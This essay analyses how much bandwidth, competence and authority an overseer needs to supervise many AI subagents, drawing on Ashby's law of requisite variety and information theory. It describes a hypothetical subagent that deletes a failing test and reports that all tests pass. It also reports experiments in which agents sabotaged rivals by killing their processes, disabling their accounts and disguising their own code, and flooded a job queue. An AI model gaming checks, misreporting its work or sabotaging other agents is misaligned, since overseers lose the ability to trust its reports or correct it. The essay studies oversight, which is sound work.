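# How much overseer capacity is needed to supervise many capable AI subagents

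## What an overseer of many subagents has to do

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the result, and plans again until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Many agents can work on one task at once. Usually a lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and receives their reports. The overseer is the person, team or AI system responsible for noticing when subagents go wrong and correcting the problem. How much an overseer must be able to take in, judge and do is an old question. Engineers have asked it about control systems since the 1950s, and management scholars have asked it about supervisors for longer.

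Groups of agents are already large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, a product announcement of May 2026, describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel in one session of the company's coding tool. The tool's manual, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, limits a run to 1,000 agents, of which 16 can work at once unless the user changes the setting. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run on Fermat's Last Theorem in which one lead agent had 999 helpers. Software is ahead of most fields in using such groups. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, talked to firms and found that few deliberately connect agents with one another, with coding tools among the exceptions.

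### Fifty subagents and one person

Suppose an online shop wants to replace its payment system. A lead agent splits the job among 50 subagents, assigning one the refund code, another the receipts, another the tests, and the rest other parts. Each subagent returns a paragraph on what it did. The lead agent combines the paragraphs and tells the engineer who asked for the work that the new system is ready. If the shop charges its customers twice the following week, that engineer has to explain why.

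Reid and colleagues think someone like that engineer should answer for each agent's actions and the guardrails around it, much as managers answer for their staff. They don't say how many agents one person can answer for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

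A lot depends on what information the engineer has. Each subagent leaves a full record of every action it took and the result. In the payment job, that includes every file it opened, every command it ran and every error message. The paragraph the engineer receives is a status report, which describes the subagent's state in far less detail. Claude Code separates the two by design. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, only a subagent's final message goes back to the lead agent that started it. The tool stores the intermediate steps in separate files, outside the lead agent's context. This saves the lead agent from processing dozens of files it doesn't need. The lead agent may then shorten the message further before the person sees it.

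By a rough estimate, an engineer would need more than four working weeks to read everything our 50 subagents write, but only half an hour to read a 150-word paragraph from each. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 agents, without a lead, set to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 140 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 70,000 per session. If each of our subagents writes that much, together they write 3.5 million tokens, or 2.6 million words at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take around 175 hours. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the file contents and test logs that the agents read, and because people read code more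 slowly than ordinary prose.

### Observe, judge, decide, intervene

Oversight consists of four steps. The overseer has to observe what the subagents are doing, judge whether it is acceptable, decide what to do about it, and intervene while that can still make a difference. Much the same list turns up in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, set it out, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that a person can monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. (These duties don't bind anyone yet. The EU has put them off to December 2027 for some kinds of system and August 2028 for others.)

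An error gets through if any step is missing. Say subagent 31 can't get a test of the refund code to pass, so it deletes the test and reports that all tests pass, which is literally true. The deletion is in the full record, but the engineer reads only the subagent's one-paragraph report, so they never see the deletion and can't judge it.

Or the engineer opens the record, sees a long column of passed tests and concludes that refunds work. The engineer has observed the results correctly but misjudged what they show. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, worries that people see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

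Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and nobody had decided which language to use. None of the agents knew about the others at the start, and they soon took one another for saboteurs. They killed each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with two of the older models either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled, whereas 98% of the runs with a newer model, Mythos 5, ended in a truce. A person could presumably have ended the dispute in any run with one sentence naming the language.

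An overseer also has to act quickly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited room, and they flooded it with small programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. If a person had taken one minute to notice the flood, understand it and press stop, each program would already have sent 1,800 requests. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that has already paid out the wrong refunds may not have left one.

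Because the steps form a chain, their success rates multiply. An overseer might notice 90% of errors, judge 90% of those correctly, make the right decision in 90% of the remaining cases, and act in time in 90% of those. About a third of the errors would still survive, even though this overseer sounds careful, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66. This is one reason to be wary when a company says it has a "human in the loop". The presence of an approval button tells evaluators very little about how well the oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar complaint and proposes that evaluators measure detection, the quality and speed of interventions, the overseer's mental load, and the quality of recovery.

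### Bandwidth, competence and authority

People who say an overseer lacks capacity may mean different things, and more of one kind of capacity won't make up for a shortage of another.

Those 175 hours are a problem of bandwidth, which is how much the overseer can read in the time available. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource in oversight. On that view, the overseer's main work is choosing which agents to check and setting rules for when an agent must stop and ask.

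Competence is the overseer's ability to judge what they read. With two free months, the engineer could read all 50 records and still miss a flaw in the encryption because they don't know what sound encryption looks like. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Researchers in this field look for ways to help a less capable overseer, human or machine, catch a more capable system's errors.

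Winninger (2026) tried one such way in *Steerability via constraints*, planting 11 backdoors (deliberate security holes) in Python code and having a small AI model look for them. The model found six in ordinary code. It found ten when the code followed strict conventions and the model also had a simple tool for searching the documentation, and each change helped on its own. The reviewer was the same model throughout, so competence seems to depend partly on the work under review. The gain was only four backdoors out of 11, though, and I expect the detection rates to change a good deal in a larger test.

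Authority is the set of responses open to the overseer. In a Claude Code workflow, a person can pause the run, stop or restart a single agent, or stop everything. They can answer requests for permission but can't give the run any other input partway through, and Anthropic's manual advises anyone who wants to sign off between stages to run each stage separately. So an engineer who sees that subagent 12 has misunderstood the tax rules can stop it but can't explain the rules to it. The law of requisite variety, a theorem from cybernetics, defines precisely how much a short list of responses limits an overseer.

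Having permission to act is also different from having a workable action to take, a distinction that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws. An intervention can take too much effort, cause too much delay or do harm of its own. In Claude Code, for example, if the engineer stops subagent 12 and later relaunches the same script, the tool reruns subagent 12 and every agent that started after it, including those that had finished. With 50 subagents starting in order, correcting subagent 12 means rerunning 38 others, so some engineers will let a doubtful result stand.

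*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an earlier list of what makes an overseer effective: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control and the right intentions. The first two correspond to authority and competence. The other two concern whether the overseer is too tired to use that authority and competence, or doesn't care to. The list doesn't include bandwidth as a separate item. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary knowledge, training and authority. Similarly, the Act sets no limit on how many agents one person may watch.

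### Safety and quality of work

Overseeing for quality means judging how good the work is, including whether the new payment code runs, how fast it is, and whether next year's engineers will be able to read it. Overseeing for safety means making sure that nothing unacceptable happens along the way, such as a leak of card numbers. Work can be poor in quality but safe, or good in quality but unsafe. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build fantasy games, and the games didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were far too hard to learn, but they harmed nobody. In the dispute over programming languages, an agent could deliver a good program after locking its rivals out of their accounts.

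The two jobs may need different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* distinguishes experts in the subject, who can tell whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

They also require different amounts of reading. Suppose the engineer closely reads five of the 50 records, chosen at random. If ten subagents did sloppy work, there is a 69% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and the engineer also gets a rough sense of the general standard. If a single subagent copied the customer database to somewhere it shouldn't be, the chance of picking that record is 10%. Raising the chance to 90% would mean reading 45 records. Random checks can therefore work fairly well for judging quality but are poor at catching rare dangers, unless the overseer has some other way to know where to look.

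### Bits and entropy

Comparing how much subagents do with how much an overseer can take in requires a common unit. One such unit is the bit, from the information theory that the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as how a fair coin landed. In general, learning which of N equally likely outcomes occurred gives log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. Learning the result of a fair six-sided die roll therefore gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

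The figure of 2.58 yes-or-no questions per die is an average over many dice. For one die, a good questioner needs two or three questions, depending on the result. Five dice rolled together have 7,776 possible results, and 13 questions are enough to tell them apart because 2 to the power 13 is 8,192. That is 2.6 questions per die, and larger batches can get even closer to 2.58.

The number of distinguishable states, or its logarithm in bits, is what cyberneticians call variety. A coin has a variety of two, or one bit, even if someone has bent it so that it nearly always lands heads. Entropy takes the odds into account. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs, so rare outcomes carry more, and the entropy H is the average over all outcomes:

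H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

For a fair coin or die, this gives the same figure as before. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. For a die that shows six half the time, with the other faces equally likely, the average is 2.16 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

If a subagent can report only "done" or "failed", and it reports "done" 98 times in 100, each report carries 0.14 bits on average. That is about a seventh of what a fair coin toss carries, because the engineer could nearly always have guessed the report. A "failed" report carries 5.6 bits. But entropy doesn't measure how much an outcome matters, so a bit about a misspelt comment counts the same as a bit about a deleted database.

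## The law of requisite variety

A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep outcomes acceptable, such as a thermostat or a goalkeeper. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby looked for a limit that applies to all regulators. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) concluded that the number of different responses a regulator can make limits how well it can regulate. He called this the law of requisite variety, and returned to it in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*, a 1958 paper on the control of complex systems.

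Ashby began from the observation that good regulation hides disturbances. Suppose a laboratory tests two heated water baths for a day with the same draughts and splashes of cold water. One bath's temperature record shows when each draught came. The better bath's record is nearly flat, so nobody could tell from it that there had been any draughts. In Ashby's view, a regulator stops the variety of the disturbances from reaching the thing it protects.

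### A game played on a table

Ashby turned regulation into a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). They share a table. D picks a row, R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. This is his simplest table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get an *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. It can always get a *b* or a *c* too. In another of Ashby's tables, with five rows and four columns, R can always get an *a*, but it can't get a *b* when D plays the third row, and no cell contains a *c*.

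Few generalizations hold for every possible table, so Ashby restricted himself to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, a single response never gives the same outcome against two different disturbances, so whenever D changes its move, R must change its own to keep the outcome the same.

The proof is short. Say the table has r rows and c columns, and R decides in advance how it will answer each row. This marks one cell in every row, or r cells in all. Any given outcome can fill at most one marked cell in each column, so it fills at most c of them. Filling all r cells therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes:

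number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Ashby's slogan for this was that variety can destroy variety.

### Twelve disturbances, three responses

For example, a cold store might warm by 1 to 12 degrees when a delivery comes in, depending on the load, and its cooler might have three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The cells below show how many degrees too warm the store ends up (or too cold, if negative), with a good choice of setting in bold.

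| Warming from delivery | Take off 0 | Take off 4 | Take off 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | −3 | −7 |
| 2 | **2** | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | **3** | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | **4** | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | **1** | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | **2** | −2 |
| 7 | 7 | **3** | −1 |
| 8 | 8 | **4** | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | **1** |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | **2** |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | **3** |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | **4** |

The store always ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm. With 12 disturbances and three settings, no way of choosing the settings could produce fewer than four outcomes, because 12 ÷ 3 is 4. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 12, or about 3.58, and the responses have a variety of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, the variety of four outcomes.

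A cooler with four well-chosen settings could reduce the number of outcomes to three, and one with six could reduce it to two. Adding only a fifth setting would not lower the number below three, because 12 ÷ 5 is 2.4, which has to be rounded up. Holding the store at one exact temperature takes twelve settings.

The law covers only the number of different outcomes, not how bad they are. Suppose the three settings lowered the temperature by 0, 1 or 2 degrees instead. The cooler could still limit the outcomes to four, but the store would be 1, 4, 7 or 10 degrees too warm. A sensible owner would lower the temperature by 2 degrees every time, which gives twelve different outcomes but keeps the store a degree cooler on average.

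The law gives a floor on the number of outcomes, but the regulator can't always reach it. Ashby illustrated his proof with a table of nine rows and three columns, for which the floor is three outcomes. The regulator can get no lower than five, because two of the rows share no outcome with any other row and the remaining seven need at least three. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) writes the law as an equation: the smallest possible variety of outcomes equals disturbance variety minus response variety, or zero if that is negative. The equation is right for the cold store, but it understates the minimum for Ashby's table.

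### When one response suits several disturbances

In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes by serving sherry to either man or gin to Mrs. B. Two drinks are therefore enough for the three possible guests, and the whisky adds to the variety of his responses without helping him.

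This doesn't break the law, because the butler's table doesn't meet its condition. If the only outcomes are a contented guest and a discontented one, the sherry column contains "contented" twice. Ashby showed that if an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can fill up to k × c of the marked cells, so the floor drops to r/(k × c), which is log₂ k bits lower.

If the owner of the cold store adds insulation that halves the warming, the two smallest loads both warm it by 1 degree, the next two by 2 degrees, and so on up to 6. Then k is 2 and the floor is two outcomes, which a cooler that takes off 0, 2 or 4 degrees can reach. If the insulation were so good that every delivery had the same effect, the store would need no cooler to keep its temperature constant. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls such a reduction in the effects of disturbances buffering.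 Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell protects it from bites and blows without having to tell them apart, with a fencer without armour, who has to watch for and parry every thrust.

People often omit the condition on columns when they restate the law. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI agents as the claim that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. The butler is a counterexample to that version.

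*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) objects that the law is a limited tautology and that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contrary cases. Ashby would have agreed that the law is not empirical. He wrote that it owes nothing to experiment and that no new device could overthrow it, because it is a statement about which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. The disagreement is about how often real systems fit the kind of table the law describes. The theorem can't settle that, so anyone who applies the law to a real system has to find out how many of its disturbances a single response can handle.

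### The law in terms of entropy

Counting treats a disturbance that comes every day and one that comes once a century as equals. Ashby also proved a version that takes the odds into account:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, respectively. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains when the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to a given disturbance in the same way.

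The counterpart here to the condition on columns is that, for any fixed response, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). The joint entropy of D and R can be expanded in either order, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E. A joint entropy is at most the sum of the individual entropies, here H(R) + H(E). Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

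If all twelve deliveries are equally likely and the cooler always picks the setting in bold, the formula gives 3.58 + 0 − 1.58, or 2 bits as before. If the cooler picked its settings at random, its response would have 1.58 bits of uncertainty even when the delivery was known. The floor would then go back up to 3.58 bits, because the cooler's variety would no longer reduce it.

Errors also limit how much uncertainty the cooler can remove. Suppose it picks the right setting 80% of the time and each of the two wrong settings 10% of the time. H(R|D) is then 0.92 bits and the floor is 2.92 bits, so the cooler can remove at most 0.66 bits of uncertainty, less than half the 1.58 bits that a reliable cooler removes.

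Uneven odds make the regulator's job look easier. If one size of delivery comes 90% of the time and the other eleven share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy of the disturbances falls from 3.58 bits to 0.81. But in the long run the store will still reach at least four different temperatures, because the rare deliveries eventually arrive. The entropy version of the law gives rare events very little weight, so it can mislead anyone whose main worry is rare disasters.

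### A regulator as a communication channel

In information theory, H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, or the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. H(E) is therefore at least H(D) minus the mutual information, so a regulator can cancel only as much of the disturbance as its responses reflect. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel, which is the most information it can reliably carry in a given time.

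He gave his readers a general to practise on. The general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers keep him informed, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. Together they bring him 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. Better intelligence alone wouldn't save him. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, which is 360,000 bits a day, so even a general who knew everything could answer less than 4% of what the enemy might do. The narrower of the two channels sets the limit. (The exercise does assume that every one of those bits matters to the general, and some of them presumably concern where the enemy parks its lorries.)

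Ashby tied his law to the tenth theorem in Shannon's 1948 paper. In the theorem, a noisy line garbles a message, and an observer who can see both ends sends corrections along a second line. Shannon proved that the corrections can remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors if the second line's capacity is at least the uncertainty that the noise leaves about the message, but not if it is smaller. If the noisy line flips one random binary digit in ten, that uncertainty is 0.47 bits per digit.

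Ashby treats the noise as the disturbance and the correction line as the regulator. The message becomes a constant, since a thermostat in effect "transmits" an unchanging 20 degrees. The match isn't complete, because Ashby's law establishes only that enough capacity is necessary, while Shannon also proved that it is sufficient if long messages are cleverly coded.

### How much an extra bit of information is worth

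Ashby's law needs its condition on columns because some actions reduce variety without any knowledge of the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, found a way to do without the condition by giving such actions a term of their own:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. ΔH(closed) is the entropy that the controller removes when it acts on what it observes. ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any controller could remove with the same actions but without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between system and controller, which measures how much the controller learned by observing. Each bit it learns lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

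Suppose a controller can only leave a coin alone or turn it over, and the coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the controller acts without looking, the coin stays random. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can produce heads every time, which removes the coin's one bit of entropy. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it gains only 0.53 bits, and the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, which lowers the entropy by the same 0.53 bits. If the controller could also set the coin to heads from either side, it could remove the whole bit without looking.

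Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that shows why the bound holds. A reading reduces the controller's uncertainty about the system by I(X;C) bits on average. The controller is then in the same position as a blind controller facing the remaining uncertainty, so it can remove no more of it than a blind controller could. ΔH(open) has to be the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve from any starting odds, because a reading changes the odds and some actions work better from some odds than from others.

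The bound also matters for systems that become less predictable on their own, such as chaotic systems, where small differences grow and a controller's knowledge of the state goes out of date. If the uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

The subagent reports that nearly always read "done" carried 0.14 bits of information each. An engineer who saw nothing else could therefore remove at most 0.14 bits more uncertainty per report than one who read no reports.

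Like Ashby's entropy version, the bound doesn't depend on which outcomes are wanted. A controller that always misreads the coin always produces tails. The outcome has zero entropy and the controller's readings carry a full bit of information, so it scores as well as a controller that always gets heads. Touchette and Lloyd treat low entropy as necessary for control but don't claim that it is sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broad family of cost functions, which can count some outcomes as worse than others.

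### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A regulator that needs information about a system may also need a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and concluded that a brain must learn by building models of its surroundings.

Conant and Ashby considered a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R, which together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome 1 and sometimes an action leading to outcome 2. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall when in that state, because this would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome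 in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but varying among them adds complexity without lowering the entropy. So the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 explainer, gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator tosses a coin in one of them, so one outcome has a probability of 5/6 and another has a probability of 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. Removing the coin toss so that every state leads to the same outcome reduces the entropy to zero.

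The good regulator theorem is sound, but it has little to do with models. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In the proof, "model" means only that the regulator's action depends on the system's state in a fixed way. A device that copies its input to its output therefore counts as a model and, as the explainer points out, so does one that always takes the same action in some set-ups. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer the state. "Good" means low entropy, so a thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350°F (177°C) counts as a good regulator.

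Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that the regulator needs memory. Information arrives in two batches. The regulator stores some of the first batch and loses the rest, and then the second batch determines which decision it faces. Suppose the first batch is a day of weather readings. If the only possible decision is whether to take an umbrella, one stored bit is enough. But if somebody may offer a bet on rain at any odds, a regulator that stored only "probably rain" will sometimes take the wrong side. To bet well at all odds, it has to store the exact probability of rain given the readings, but it needs nothing else from them.

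Wentworth proved the general version for a regulator that makes the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any two different conclusions from the first batch of data would call for different choices in at least one decision. The regulator then stores the equivalent of the full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the data it has received, which most people would call a model. Real regulators rarely meet these conditions exactly, and I take the result mainly as a reason to expect richer models where the decisions are more varied. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, extends the original entropy argument to regulators with imperfect information about the system and to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

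Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also find that the 1970 proof establishes less than its title claims, since it covers only regulators without needless complexity. Their own theorem covers any regulator that can keep its system within acceptable limits indefinitely from some starting point. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals come in. Because the theorem is so general, these beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the machine. None of these theorems shows that an overseer needs a detailed picture of everything it oversees.

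### Having enough responses isn't enough

Ashby's law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for good regulation. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room and cools a cold one, has exactly as many responses as one wired correctly. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that the regulator must also know which response suits which disturbance.

The table also omits the cost of each response. Turning a dial and closing a factory each take up one column, so a regulator can have ample variety by the table's count but be unable to afford most of its responses.

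The game also ignores timing. D moves, R sees the move, and the outcome is settled only after R responds. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow, whose brain has a centre that generates heat only after the blood has cooled. The cow's skin also senses cold air and starts the heating before the blood temperature drops. A regulator that detects disturbances only through their effect on the outcome can never keep the outcome perfectly constant, even if it has a response to every disturbance.

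The law also does not specify the regulator, R, which can be one person, a person with good tools, or a whole organisation. Ashby asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That figure is for Hitler alone. Counting the officials and police who carried out his orders as part of R raises the limit, provided that they use their own capacity for the same ends.

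## Whether an overseer must match the variety of its subagents

On a quick reading, Ashby's law rules out most of the supervision that people now attempt with AI agents. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The overseer is the regulator of what a group of subagents brings about.
2. The group can do more distinguishable things than the overseer has responses.
3. By Ashby's law, a regulator with too few responses lets some unacceptable outcomes through.
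4. So an overseer cannot supervise a group that has more variety than the overseer does.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) make a similar argument in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies. They write that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because agents' variety grows combinatorially while a person's stays fixed. Something in this argument must be wrong, since one caretaker can look after a thousand thermostats.

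### Thermostats that look after themselves

An office block might have a thousand rooms, each with its own heater and thermostat. Each heater is either on or off, so together the heaters have a variety of 1,000 bits. The caretaker doesn't know which heaters are on and doesn't need to, because the thermostats adjust for the weather and open windows. The caretaker deals only with thermostats that break. If each thermostat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking on a given day, independently of the rest, the day's breakages carry 11.4 bits of information on average.

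Ashby made the same point with a water bath that is disturbed by a draught, sunshine or a cold object, one at a time. Over a year it might meet 400 disturbances, in any of 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, so specifying the sequence takes 634 bits. Someone regulating the bath by hand would have to supply all 634 bits. They could instead build a machine that gives each disturbance its proper response. There are 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each of three disturbances, so choosing the right machine takes only 4.75 bits, once. The machine then works as long as the bath meets only those three disturbances.

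Subagents are regulators too. They run tests, read the error messages and try again, so the overseer faces only the problems they fail to fix. Wang and colleagues, whose "agent cybernetics" applies Ashby's law to the agent and its surroundings, want an agent to have many possible actions so that it can cope with whatever it meets. Telukunta and colleagues count the same variety as a burden on the overseer. But a subagent may try nine different fixes before the tests pass, and none of that variety need concern the engineer. The variety that matters to the overseer is in the outcomes that the subagents fail to control.

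The errors that reach the overseer may be few, but they tend to be hard to see because subagents have already corrected the ones they could detect. Nobody complained about the deleted refund test, as they would about a room left cold by a broken thermostat.

An overseer can also be responsible for a group without regulating it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

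### Contracts that all differ

A controller needs to distinguish between two states only if they call for different responses. Berrisford (2019) gives the example of a thermostat in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*. A scale that runs from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius would have more marks in Fahrenheit, but the thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so it needs to distinguish only two states of the room.

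The overseer's responses combine just as the subagents' states do. If each of 50 subagents is either working or stuck, the group has over a quadrillion possible states. An engineer who can restart any of the subagents can choose from just as many sets of restarts, but may not have time to carry out the restarts needed.

Suppose a thousand agents each draft one contract a day, every one for a different client, and one lawyer oversees them all. A contract can be worded in countless ways, but nearly all the differences are harmless. Say 5% of the contracts contain one serious mistake, and each mistake needs one of 300 equally likely corrections. On average, identifying the faulty contracts takes 286 bits a day, and specifying the corrections takes another 411. Together that is about 60 times what the caretaker has to deal with, but it still isn't much. At 2 bits a letter, the rate of Ashby's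 signallers, the lawyer could identify the faulty contracts and specify every correction in a message of about 350 letters.

Bits measure how much the overseer has to know, but not how much work it takes to find out. To find the mistakes, the lawyer would need 250 hours to read each day's contracts, at 15 minutes per contract.

The lawyer can reduce the 700 bits by having another agent redraft the contract, a single response that suits any of the 300 mistakes if the second agent gets it right. The mistakes may also have a common source. If 40 of the 50 come from one faulty template, correcting the template fixes all 40. Ashby called such a pattern a constraint, and thought that a regulator that can't gain capacity or lower its standards can only hope to find one.

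### How many outcomes are good enough

Ashby's law only counts outcomes, and a varied set of them may all be acceptable. To show that an unacceptable one must get through takes one more step. As before, take r disturbances, c responses and outcomes that appear at most k times in a column. If a of the outcomes are acceptable, together they can fill at most a × k × c of the r marked cells. Failure is therefore certain only if

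r > a × k × c

The cold store had 12 possible deliveries, three settings and no repeated outcomes within a column. An owner who accepts anything from 1 to 4 degrees too warm accepts four outcomes. Since 12 isn't greater than 4 × 1 × 3, the law doesn't rule out satisfying this owner every time, and the cooler does so. An owner who accepts only 1 to 3 degrees too warm accepts three outcomes. Since 12 is greater than 3 × 1 × 3, the cooler will sometimes fail to satisfy this owner.

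Ashby listed lowering one's standards among the ways to make regulation possible, though he thought it a trivial one. Some people would refuse to do this. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and that partial safety doesn't exist where human survival is at stake. Refusing makes sense in his worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself. Lower standards can be acceptable when errors do less harm, such as when a lawyer accepts a clumsy sentence in a contract.

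An overseer that can't prevent every failure still has some choice over which ones to prevent. Ashby's example is an ecologist who lacks the capacity to control every infection but may choose to control viruses and leave the bacteria. The argument's conclusion should therefore be that a small overseer can't prevent every failure, which is much weaker than the claim that it can't supervise.

### The stop button

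If no contract goes out, no combination of the 300 mistakes can hurt a client. In Ashby's table, the column for stopping everything has the same outcome in every row, so k equals r. Under Ashby's law, one person with a stop button could then keep any number of subagents harmless.

An overseer that stops its subagents loses the work they would have done. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. Stopping must also be safe. A caretaker who switches off a thousand heaters in January, for example, will have burst pipes.

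The lawyer therefore needs to know when to stop the agents. Suppose that on one day in 100 they are about to do something that would cost £1 million, such as sending a client's papers to the other side. Stopping them in time prevents this but loses £20,000 of work.

| When the lawyer presses stop | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Never | £10,000 |
| Every day | £20,000 |
| Only on the disastrous days | £200 |
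| On an alarm that catches 90% of disasters and goes off on 5% of ordinary days | £2,170 |
| On an alarm that catches 90% of disasters and goes off on 40% of ordinary days | £9,100 |

The button is the same in every row. With the worse alarm, it's hardly worth having.

Knowing for certain whether today is a disastrous day takes only 0.08 bits a day on average, but getting those bits may take a lot of work. The lawyer might have to read everything, and even that might not be enough. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) describes one agent that reads confidential papers about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. The rules permit both actions. The breach occurs only if something from the papers reached the desk, and an overseer can't tell that from a plain log of who did what. It also matters at what stage the person reviews the work. *From Language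 Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of its steps.

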